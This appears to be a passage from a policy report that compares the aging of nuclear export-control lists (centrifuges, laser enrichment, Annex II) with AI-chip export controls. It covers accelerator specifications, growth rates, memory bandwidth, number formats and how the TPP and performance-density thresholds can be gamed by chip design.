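The Canadian nuclear regulator's *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations* puts more weight on technology, attributing the revision to developments that had raised, lowered or altered the threat from particular items. That explanation fits the changes to the bearings and motor electronics, but is less apt for the systems that remove uranium gas from a plant, where much of the rewriting replaced temperatures and pressures with a plain description of what the equipment does. Annex II still has the older wording for all these items.

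### Lasers and 3D printing

Laser enrichment is the technology most likely to change this assessment. It needs no centrifuges and instead uses light tuned so that uranium-235 absorbs it and uranium-238 does not. Its commercial history has been discouraging. According to Acton in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the United States Enrichment Corporation gave up on the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 it dropped an Australian laser process called Silex as too expensive and turned to centrifuges. General Electric bought the rights to Silex three years later.

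Annex I lists the manufacture or assembly of laser-based systems, and Annex II lists the lasers and related equipment. Mayhew suggests reviewing these entries because lasers have advanced since 1997, but a state that built a laser enrichment system today would still have something to declare. The drafters could include lasers because researchers had already spent decades on laser enrichment without producing a commercial plant. New enrichment methods have matured slowly enough for governments to list them in advance.

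3D printing raises a different problem because it changes how people make equipment without necessarily changing the equipment. Annex I covers the manufacture of rotor tubes by any method, including printing. The Suppliers Group's dual-use list is more likely to miss printed equipment because it controls the machines that usually make rotors, such as flow-forming and filament-winding machines, and a workshop with a suitable printer might not need them. Sevini and colleagues record the panel's suggestion that Annex I could include the printing of certain nuclear components. The panel gave no example of a component that a state had already printed, so for now this is more a reason to watch the dual-use list than evidence of a gap in it.

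### Why the lists have aged slowly

Settled physics may be one reason the list misses so little, but it helped only because the drafters described the centrifuge's operating principle and left performance out. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) traces American centrifuge research back to 1934, and every machine in the table above uses the same principle, yet performance has risen more than 200-fold. If the drafters had instead set a minimum output at the best Urenco figure of the 1990s, about 40 SWU a year, the list would cover the TC-21 but miss the P-1 and P-2, the older, simpler machines that a new nuclear programme would be most likely to copy.

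This suggests that the wording is a second explanation. Annex II is a fair test because it has both entries defined by purpose and entries that contain numbers or name a particular design. Most of the entries that aged contain numbers or name a design: the rotor diameter, the motor frequencies, the pump standard and the 100-gram exemption. Another covers only two types of mass spectrometer, an instrument for analysing the uranium gas, although several other types exist.

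Wording entries by purpose has drawbacks, however. The entry on fuel fabrication refers broadly to equipment that touches or controls the flow of nuclear material, and Mayhew worries that governments will fail to report items because they can't tell what the entry includes. Wording by purpose also doesn't help with items the drafters never mentioned, like the centrifuge valves. It does keep an entry applicable when the same equipment improves, which is mostly how centrifuges have changed.

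The third explanation is that the amount of material a bomb needs does not grow when enrichment technology improves, so a machine that was dangerous in 1970 is still dangerous. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb, and sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures are conventions, and Mayhew cites an estimate that 2 to 4 kg of plutonium might be enough.

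The arithmetic shows what progress does change. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, if the waste stream still contains 0.3% uranium-235. The number of machines that could do this in a year falls steeply from one generation to the next:

| Machine | SWU per year assumed | Machines needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P-1 | 2.5 | about 2,100 |
| P-2 | 5.5 | about 1,000 |
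| TC-21 | 100 | about 54 |
| AC100 | 330 | about 16 |

A US demonstration project at Piketon, Ohio, also has sixteen advanced centrifuges, according to WISE Uranium Project's *Conversion/Enrichment USA*. Better machines make a secret plant smaller and easier to hide. At large commercial plants, the related problem is speed. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that an operator who reconfigured one-eighth of a large plant could produce 17 significant quantities a month. Inspectors have to respond to both developments, but neither requires a new control-list entry for rotors.

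The fixed amount also explains why over-coverage causes so few problems in nuclear lists. Annex II still includes equipment for gaseous diffusion, although the industry has moved to centrifuges. Keeping these entries does little harm because hardly anyone trades in the equipment, and deleting them would exempt equipment for a method that still works.

Of the three explanations, the fixed amount and the purpose wording seem to matter most, and they depend on each other. Old entries remain useful because the danger is constant, and they also cover new machines because they are worded by purpose. Settled physics matters mainly because it let the drafters name the right parts.

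### Kemp's objection to relying on lists

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes the point about old machines much further. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. Kemp relies on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million.

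If Kemp is right, updating a nuclear export list matters less than it seems. A revision might add the rotor of the newest centrifuge, but a government satisfied with a 1960s design could ignore the list. Existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the study. Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

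The record of actual programmes is less clear-cut. Pakistan worked from Dutch and German designs, Iran's first centrifuge was a version of the P-1, and Iraq's secret programme relied heavily on imports. These cases don't refute Kemp's claim, which is about what states could do, but they suggest that many governments prefer buying or copying to starting from scratch. Export controls can at least block these easier options.

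The argument is weaker against lists used for declarations. A state that makes its own rotor tubes and imports nothing still has to declare the workshop under Annex I. A government that wanted a secret bomb would presumably leave it out, but doing so would break a legal commitment, and inspectors who found the workshop would not need to prove what the rotors were for.

### Is Annex II "increasingly outdated"?

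Goodman and Stern use that phrase because Annex II lacks so many of the later changes to the trigger list. They expect the gap to widen, perhaps at a faster rate, as interest in small modular reactors and advanced fuel cycles grows.

They are right that the list is incomplete, though judging by Mayhew's 38 items, new technology seems to be responsible for only a minority of the gaps. How much the gaps matter depends on the purpose of the annexes, which is to give inspectors a fuller picture of a state's nuclear activities. A missing item deprives inspectors of one clue among several. During the negotiations, Richard Hooper, an IAEA official, distinguished equipment whose presence proves that someone is producing nuclear material from equipment that only suggests it. The drafters covered most of the first kind. The valves are the clearest exception, because valves made for individual centrifuges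 have no other use and every centrifuge plant needs them.

The forecast about new reactors is the stronger part of Goodman and Stern's case, because some old omissions are becoming more important. Annex II has no entry for systems that convert uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride. In 1997 the compound mattered mainly as the feed for electromagnetic separation, which almost nobody used. It now also has uses in molten salt reactors and some newer reprocessing techniques, so the original omission leaves more activity off the list each year.

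## How fast do AI chips and their memory change?

Since late 2022, Nvidia has released a new data-centre accelerator about once a year. Between the A100 (2020) and Rubin (2026), 8-bit computing speed rose about 70% a year, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, rose about 50% a year. By comparison, centrifuge output grew about 10% a year between Zippe's machine and Urenco's TC-21.

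### Accelerators shipped since 2020

The table includes only chips that have shipped in quantity. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second and exclude gains from "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and lets makers advertise twice the speed.

| Chip | First volume shipments | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
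| Nvidia A100 | May 2020 (80 GB version: late 2020) | 312 | 624 | 80 GB HBM2e | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | Q4 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | Q3 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB HBM3e | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | Q4 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 192 GB HBM3e | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Mid-2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 GB HBM3e | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | August–October 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 GB HBM4 | 22 |
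| AMD MI300X | Q1 2024 | 1,307 | 2,615 | 192 GB HBM3 | 5.3 |
| AMD MI355X | Mid-2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 GB HBM3e | 8 |
| Google TPU v5p | Q4 2023 | 459 | 918 | 95 GB HBM2e | 2.8 |
| Google TPU v7 | Late 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 GB HBM3e | 7.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 667 | 1,300 | 96 GB HBM3 | 2.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 800 | about 1,500 | 128 GB HBM2e | 3.2 |

Most of these figures are the makers' own specifications. Rubin's 16-bit speed and memory come from an Nvidia table that Wccftech reproduced. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, by the cloud company CUDO Compute, lists the 8-bit speeds of Rubin and the B200. Huawei's 8-bit speed is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip shipments.

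The dates are less certain than the speeds because a new chip replaces the old one gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the H200 made up about 5% of Nvidia's combined H100 and H200 shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 25% in the third and 55% in the fourth. Revision lag is measured from the first volume shipment, so choosing the fourth quarter instead of the second would make the lag look six months shorter.

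Specifications can also change between announcement and shipment. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia announced Rubin in 2025 with a memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second but had raised the figure to 22 by January 2026. In November 2026 Nvidia confirmed that Rubin systems had shipped, having said earlier that year that production shipments would begin in the autumn. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports Rubin's sales for its first quarter of shipments, which come to nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

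Chipmakers give officials plenty of warning about new chips. In March 2025 Nvidia named the chips it planned for 2027 and 2028, and that September Huawei published a roadmap up to 2028. Officials can use these roadmaps to schedule reviews of a control list, but the Rubin case suggests waiting for the final specification before writing numbers into an entry.

### Growth in speed and bandwidth

Nvidia's H100 arrived 2.4 years after the A100, the B200 2 years after the H100, and Rubin a little under 2 years after the B200. Each was a full redesign. The H200 and B300 came between these redesigns and mainly added memory. Including them, there were four new products in just under four years after the H100.

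The A100 (May 2020) and Rubin (September 2026, the middle of its first sales quarter) are about 6.3 years apart. Over that period, 8-bit speed rose 28-fold, or 70% a year ((17,500 ÷ 624)^(1/6.3) ≈ 1.70), while 16-bit speed rose only 13-fold, or 50% a year. Memory bandwidth grew 11-fold over the 5.8 years from the 80 GB version of the A100 to Rubin, or about 51% a year. Memory capacity grew much more slowly, at about 25% a year.

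These averages depend heavily on when the measurement ends. In June 2026, just before Rubin, the same calculation would have given 41% a year for 8-bit speed and 28% for bandwidth. Rubin then multiplied 8-bit speed by 3.5 and bandwidth by 2.75 in one step. A committee that set next year's threshold by extending a smooth curve would probably have been far off in both years.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that speed per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, which is between this report's 16-bit and 8-bit results. Estimates of bandwidth growth differ more. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that bandwidth per chip doubled every four years, or grew 19% a year. It covered 47 chips and predates the H200 and later chips, so it is a poor guide to today's leading accelerators.

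Google's and AMD's chips have improved at least as fast as Nvidia's. The 8-bit speed of Google's chips rose fivefold in about two years, from the TPU v5p to the v7, and that of AMD's nearly doubled in about eighteen months. By the end of 2025, all three companies were selling or using chips with an 8-bit speed of around 5,000. A threshold based on one company's best chip would therefore have been about right for the other two.

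Amazon and Huawei were using slower chips, but many slow chips can still add up to a lot of computing. Epoch's shipment estimates imply that Google received about 1.45 million of its small TPU v5e chips in 2024. Each has about a fifth of an H100's 8-bit speed, so together they match nearly 290,000 H100s on that measure. A v5e has a TPP of roughly 3,100, below the US threshold of 4,800, though its performance density might still put it in the upper tier.

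### Why bandwidth needs its own limit

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, about 15,800, because they use the same silicon. The H200 has more and faster memory, which TPP doesn't count, and it can produce up to 1.9 times as much text per second when running one widely used model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC.

The reason is the way a language model runs. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each:

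- The parameters take up 70 GB. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can go through them about 48 times a second, which limits it to 48 tokens per second for a single user.
- Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all. At 1,979 trillion operations per second, the H100's arithmetic units could keep up with about 14,000 tokens per second.

With one user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce the waste by serving many users with each read of the parameters. In this example, it would take about 300 simultaneous users to keep the units busy. But the chip also has to store and read a separate record of each user's conversation, which takes up memory and bandwidth. The H200 has 76% more memory, so it can also serve more users at once, which probably explains why its gain of up to 90% is so much larger than its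 43% advantage in bandwidth.

During training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic is more often the limit and TPP is a better guide. TPP might be enough for a list that covers only training, but not for one that covers running large numbers of AI agents.

Chips designed around a speed threshold can combine low processing speed with high memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but more memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second. The US government extended its controls to the H20 in April 2025.

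Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from a new index that also includes memory and the links between chips. Such an index involves more judgement than a count of operations, but a gap this wide suggests that a control list based only on operations would underrate recent hardware.

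### From HBM2e to HBM4

Most of the growth in bandwidth came from faster memory stacks, and a smaller part from fitting more stacks around each chip.

| Memory type | Example | Stacks | Bandwidth per stack (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM2e | A100 (80 GB) | 5 | 0.4 |
| HBM3 | H100 | 5 | 0.67 |
| HBM3e | B200 | 8 | 1.0 |
| HBM4 | Rubin | 8 | 2.75 |

HBM4 made the largest jump because it doubles the data connections per stack from 1,024 to 2,048 and sends data faster over each one. At 11 gigabits per second per connection, a stack delivers about 2.8 terabytes per second. This matches the figure that Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, gives in a press release reproduced in Mujtaba's *Micron Begins Volume Production of 36GB HBM4, 28 Gbps PCI Gen6 SSDs*. Micron began volume shipments in the first quarter of 2026, at least four months before Rubin's first sales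 quarter began, so officials who follow memory production get another early sign of the next accelerator.

The US threshold for HBM, 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, easily covers these products. Even an HBM2e stack, at about 410 gigabytes per second on roughly 110 square millimetres, reaches 3.7. The threshold also covers little memory used outside AI, since Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM made in 2025. Few other items on an AI hardware list would have so little use outside AI. HBM also makes up a growing share of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

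An HBM entry does not cover other kinds of memory that AI systems now use. A full Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM4 and 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, according to Nvidia's datasheet. LPDDR5X is a low-power memory also found in phones and laptops, so listing it would control a huge amount of ordinary trade. It is also far slower than HBM4. Each CPU in the rack reads its LPDDR5X at 1.2 terabytes per second, while the two Rubin chips beside it read their HBM4 at a combined 44 terabytes per second.

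More seriously, a list that identified fast AI chips by their HBM would completely miss chips that run models from SRAM, which is memory built into the processor itself. Nvidia offers racks of one such chip, the Groq 3 LPU, alongside its Rubin racks. According to Hashrate Index, a vendor's site, each LPU has about 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of around 80 terabytes per second. That is more than three times Rubin's bandwidth, but it would take 576 LPUs to hold as much as one Rubin, so nobody could run a large model on a handful of them.

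### How much of the installed capacity is new

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides each type of chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of those chips. It covers the five designers in the table above, whose chips make up a large majority of the world's capacity. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the Amazon figures are the least certain.

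The AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but can't rule out chance, or a lull while buyers waited for Nvidia's Rubin chips. The growth comes from both faster chips and more of them. For example, Google's main supplier shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power.

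Total capacity has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If no chips had been retired, about 62% of the capacity in use in late 2026 would be less than a year old (1 − 1/2.6), and a little under 90% would be less than two years old.

A single generation of AI chips can grow to a large share of the world's AI computing capacity within about a year. Nvidia's B200 began shipping in volume in late 2024. By the end of 2025, the B200 and B300, in their most common rack systems, made up roughly 40% of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*.

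### How long chips stay in use

Developers stop using AI chips for the largest training runs well before the chips wear out. Epoch measured the time from each leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, starting with Nvidia's V100 from 2017. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Developers publish a model some time after training it, so the actual period of frontier use was probably a little shorter. By this measure, the H100 is about due to leave frontier training now.

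A chip that is no longer used to train the largest models can still run models or train smaller ones. Epoch expects many chips sold in 2023 or earlier to still be in use, though it notes that people disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a four-year-old chip uses nearly four times as much energy as a new one for the same work, which is one reason to replace it.

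An export list mostly has to cover the chips companies are selling this year, while a declaration list has to cover every chip a state owns. Old chips are a small share of that total only because the total has grown so much. Epoch's estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s shipped by the end of 2024. Together, these have more than twice the computing capacity of the largest known AI data centre, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. A treaty that stopped counting the H100 once it was no longer used for frontier training would leave all of that capacity undeclared.

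### Compared with centrifuges

| What grows | Growth per year | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuge output, Zippe machine to TC-21 | 10% | 7 years |
| Memory bandwidth, A100 to Rubin | 50% | 20 months |
| 16-bit speed, A100 to Rubin | 50% | 20 months |
| 8-bit speed, A100 to Rubin | 70% | 16 months |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, the rack version of the B300, has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016. Accelerators therefore improved about as much in nine years as centrifuges did in 55.

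Output per machine is a fair basis for comparing chips with centrifuges in one important respect, because better machines make a data centre or enrichment plant of a given capacity smaller and easier to hide. About 11,000 Rubin chips can match the combined 8-bit speed of 100,000 H100s, and 54 of Urenco's TC-21 centrifuges can replace about 1,000 of the older P-2s.

The units are less comparable. A SWU is a fixed amount of separation, but an 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one, so some of the 70% comes from doing less precise arithmetic. The 16-bit rate of 50% is therefore safer to compare with the centrifuge's 10%. Chip speeds are also theoretical maximums, and Epoch warns that actual performance can differ. The last row of the table has no centrifuge equivalent because it reflects how much hardware people buy as well as how good it is.

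The comparison with nuclear equipment is least useful for judging which old machines still matter. Old centrifuges stay dangerous because a bomb needs a fixed amount of enrichment. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips have improved, so each new frontier model needs more chips, even if they are the newest. Every year, an H100 provides a smaller share of the computing needed for a frontier model. But for dangerous uses that need only a fixed amount of computing, old accelerators are more like old centrifuges, and a control list would have to keep them.

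## How do new number formats and packaging upset the units of measurement?

Even if a government raised its thresholds on time every year, it could still end up with a poor list, because TPP can stop tracking how useful a chip is. Chipmakers have moved to number formats with fewer bits, packaged several pieces of silicon together, linked whole racks into one machine and designed chips mainly for running models. All of these changes affect how useful a chip with a given TPP is. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had the same problem in 2006, when it replaced a measure of computer speed that had not kept up with changes in computer design.

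### From 32 bits to 4

Until about 2017, developers trained most neural networks with 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's V100, released that year, had special circuits for multiplying 16-bit numbers. The H100 added an 8-bit floating-point format in 2022, and the B200 added a 4-bit one in 2024.

Using fewer bits per number reduces the data a chip has to move. It also shrinks the multiplying circuits, whose area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Halving the bits can therefore often double the speed, and sometimes more than double it. Qualcomm (2025), which makes AI chips, reports that going from 16 to 8 bits can double the speed at which a chip runs a model, and that 4 bits can raise it further if the hardware supports the format. Support for 4 bits is still recent. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) found that most accelerators ran models best with 8-bit integers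 or 16-bit numbers.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, these are zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. The numbers in a model vary far more than that, so the format is "block-scaled", meaning that each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, by which the chip multiplies them all. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, a scale of 0.002 lets the block represent 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.012. A block with larger numbers gets a larger scale. The scale adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number.

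Training in 4 bits is harder than running a finished model in 4 bits, because training makes a huge number of small adjustments that rounding can wipe out. The best evidence that 4-bit training works is Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in 8 bits and once in NVFP4. The prediction error was nearly the same in both runs, with a small gap opening late in training. Scores on other tests also matched, except in coding, where the 4-bit model was slightly behind. Switching to a more precise format for the last part of training narrowed the gap in error.

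Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run used roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese production model from 2024 whose developers did much of the training in 8 bits, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the 4-bit run was about a fifth the size. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026), which compares several methods on medium-sized models, cautions that its conclusions may not hold for larger production runs, for further training after pretraining, or for other 4-bit formats. It seems safe to assume that 4-bit training works at moderate scale and to plan for its use in frontier models.

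### TPP in each format

Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, halving the bits leaves the score unchanged if the speed exactly doubles. The technical notes to 3A090, which the Federal Register printed in February 2025, have three provisions that matter here:

- The bit length is "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation", so multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one counts as an 8-bit operation.
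- If a chip's formats give different scores, "the highest 'TPP' value should be evaluated against parameters in 3A090".
- If a chip can also use sparsity, its scores are "the values for processing of dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)".

The table applies these provisions to three chips, using Nvidia's specifications. Each cell gives the speed in trillions of operations per second, followed by the TPP. The 32-bit column uses Nvidia's TF32 format, which stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at lower precision.

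| Chip | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (2020) | 156 → 4,992 | 312 → 4,992 | 624 → 4,992 | 1,248 → 4,992 |
| B300 (2025) | 1,250 → 40,000 | 2,500 → 40,000 | 5,000 → 40,000 | 15,000 → 60,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,000 → 64,000 | 4,000 → 64,000 | 17,500 → 140,000 | 35,000 → 140,000 |

On the A100, the cancellation is exact. It fails on the B300 because Nvidia made the chip three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, instead of twice as fast. The earlier B200 performs about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 40,000 in every format. The B300 therefore scores 50% higher than the B200, although it does no more arithmetic per second for a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits. On Rubin, the cancellation fails between 16 and 8 bits, where the speed more than quadruples.

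TPP now overstates progress for work that still needs 16-bit numbers. Rubin is 60% faster than the B300 at 16 bits, but its TPP is 133% higher. TPP understates progress for work that can move to 4 bits, because it counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. A developer who trained in 16 bits on an A100 and moves to 4 bits on Rubin gets 112 times as many operations per second (35,000 ÷ 312), while TPP has risen only 28-fold. If 4-bit training turns out to be nearly as good as 16-bit training, TPP will have understated the gain by a factor of almost four.

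The TPP threshold of 4,800 has the same problem. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. A designer could build a chip that does only 4-bit arithmetic and keep it just under 1,200 trillion. It would perform about 60% as many operations per second as an H100 does at 8 bits, with only 30% of the H100's TPP. The chip would stay below the TPP threshold, though it might still be controlled because of its performance density.

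The notes leave two points about 4-bit formats open. They don't mention shared scales, so NVFP4 presumably counts as 4 bits. Counting it as 4.5 would raise the score by 12.5%. The larger uncertainty is which speed to use for Rubin. Nvidia advertises two 4-bit speeds, 35,000 for training and 50,000 for running models, and the higher one relies on hardware that compresses the data as it goes. The notes use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, which would give a TPP of 200,000. But if the compression works by skipping zeros, the provision on sparsity would arguably lower the score to 140,000.

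Leaving out sparsity otherwise looks like a good decision, because counting it would have doubled many chips' scores for a feature that developers often can't use. Qualcomm's researchers found that storing numbers in fewer bits generally works better than removing some of them.

### Which silicon counts

Performance density has a different weakness, because it depends on how much silicon a designer uses as well as how fast the chip is. Only dies (pieces of silicon) with logic made from modern transistors count towards the area. CSET reports that, in a November 2023 briefing, a US official said the area includes caches, the small memories built into a processor, but not separate memory stacks.

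The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, shows what a designer can do with this. It has a TPP of about 2,370, and Nvidia makes it from the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic disabled. The lower tier of 3A090 starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Here is the same TPP on three sizes of die:

| Area (square millimetres) | Performance density | Status of a data-centre chip |
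| --- | --- | --- |
| 390 | 6.1 | Upper tier |
| 600 | 4.0 | Lower tier |
| 814 (H20) | 2.9 | Outside the entry |

The H20 is about 1% below the TPP limit of 2,400 and 9% below the density limit of 3.2. Disabled circuits still count towards the chip's area, so switching off arithmetic circuits lowers both measures.

Silicon is expensive, which limits this tactic. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of modern logic to avoid the lower tier, which is the area of three to four of the largest dies factories can make. But because caches count toward the area, a designer could fill the extra space with fast memory, which lowers the density score and also makes the chip better at running models.

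Splitting a processor into several dies, or "chiplets", is harder to exploit. A processor with a TPP of 8,400 on 840 square millimetres could be split into six equal dies, each with a TPP of 1,400. Each die would still have a density of 10, but the density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, so none of the six would be in the entry if sold separately. If they were in one package or on one circuit board, US rules would add their TPPs together, and the result would be in the upper tier again.

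A buyer could still put the six on separate boards and connect them with cables. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, one purpose of the 2023 rules was to counter the use of many small chips in place of one restricted chip. Matching the TPP of an H100 now takes at least ten chips with a TPP below 1,600, or seven chips like the H20. Connecting that many is routine in a data centre with thousands of chips.

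Stacking dies also makes density ambiguous. In AMD's MI300X, eight dies that do the arithmetic sit on four larger dies that handle cache and connections. The upper layer has about 920 square millimetres of silicon and the lower layer about 1,480, all with modern transistors. The chip's TPP is roughly 20,900, so its density is 23 if only the arithmetic dies count, but 8.7 if both layers count, as the rule seems to require. Stacking can therefore lower the density score even though it puts more capability into a smaller package.

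The same question is starting to arise for memory. Each HBM stack has a base die that connects it to the processor. Samsung makes the base die of its HBM4 on an advanced logic process, whereas it made earlier generations' base dies on the same process as the memory above them, according to *ISSCC 2026 NVIDIA and Broadcom CPO*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Read literally, the rule might now count the base die as logic.

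Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,000 on 600 square millimetres, and four HBM4 stacks, each with a base die of 110 square millimetres. Its density is 6.7 without the base dies and 3.8 with them, so counting them would move it from the upper tier to the lower one. The 2023 briefing suggests excluding the base dies, as does the separate HBM entry, which treats an attached control die as part of the memory. But officials gave that briefing before HBM4 existed, and an exporter has a reason to prefer the literal reading, which counts the base dies.

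### Racks and linked chips

CSET explains that the US rules calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. Nvidia now sells racks with fast links between 72 accelerators on many boards, which lets software use them much like one very large accelerator. For developers, the rack is often a more meaningful unit than the board.

In November 2026 US officials applied TPP to whole sites for the first time in these chip rules. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that share work as a unified whole count as one. The limit equals about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 200 B300s.

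Whether a single Rubin rack exceeds the 12 million limit depends on which 4-bit figure is used. Its 72 chips total 10.1 million at 140,000 each, but 14.4 million at 200,000 each. The ambiguity can therefore decide whether a rack needs a licence, though it hardly matters for a single chip, which is far above 4,800 either way.

The new rule counts chips in 3A090 and related entries, so chips outside those entries apparently don't count toward the site limit. An older rule covers some weaker chips if they are going into a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system with at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated in 2025 that about 2,700 H20s would reach this threshold. The definition suits scientific computing, which needs precise numbers, but chips with only 8-bit and 4-bit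 units would add nothing to the total.

Huawei relies on linking chips because each of its chips is weaker than Nvidia's. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with a TPP of about 12,800, less than a third of the B200's. Together they perform about 307,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180,000 trillion for a rack of 72 B200s. Huawei's system takes up more space and uses much more power, but a country with plenty of electricity may accept that.

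US export rules don't stop Huawei from selling chips inside China, so this matters more for a declaration list than for export controls. The US threshold of 4,800 would cover the 910C. If negotiators chose a threshold of 15,000, to include the H100 but little below it, a state could leave every chip in a system faster than a B200 rack off its declaration. A low threshold per chip would help. A separate limit on linked systems would also help, but inspectors would then have to establish how the chips are connected.

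### Chips for running models

IFP criticizes TPP mainly over inference, which means running a trained model. It estimates that the H20 runs inference 20% faster than the H100, despite having a much lower TPP. The estimate matches the ratio of their memory bandwidths (4 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.19), so it describes work limited by how fast the chip can read memory.

That situation is common, but not the only one. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, an H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and about 0.47 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for each user's next token. With more than about 37 simultaneous users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and with more than about 44, the H100 is faster. This estimate leaves out the time needed to read each user's stored conversation, which would favour the H20. The H20 is therefore better than the H100 at some kinds of inference and much worse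 at others, and TPP cannot show which.

When officials designed the 2022 controls, inference played a small part in developing frontier models. IFP points out that developers now use it to generate training data, to carry out reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts), and to let models reason longer before answering. A list meant only to limit training therefore has to cover inference to some extent.

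The HBM entry doesn't solve this because it excludes memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. IFP proposed either controlling data-centre chips that contain restricted HBM or adding a threshold for memory bandwidth. It preferred the second option because officials could adjust the threshold.

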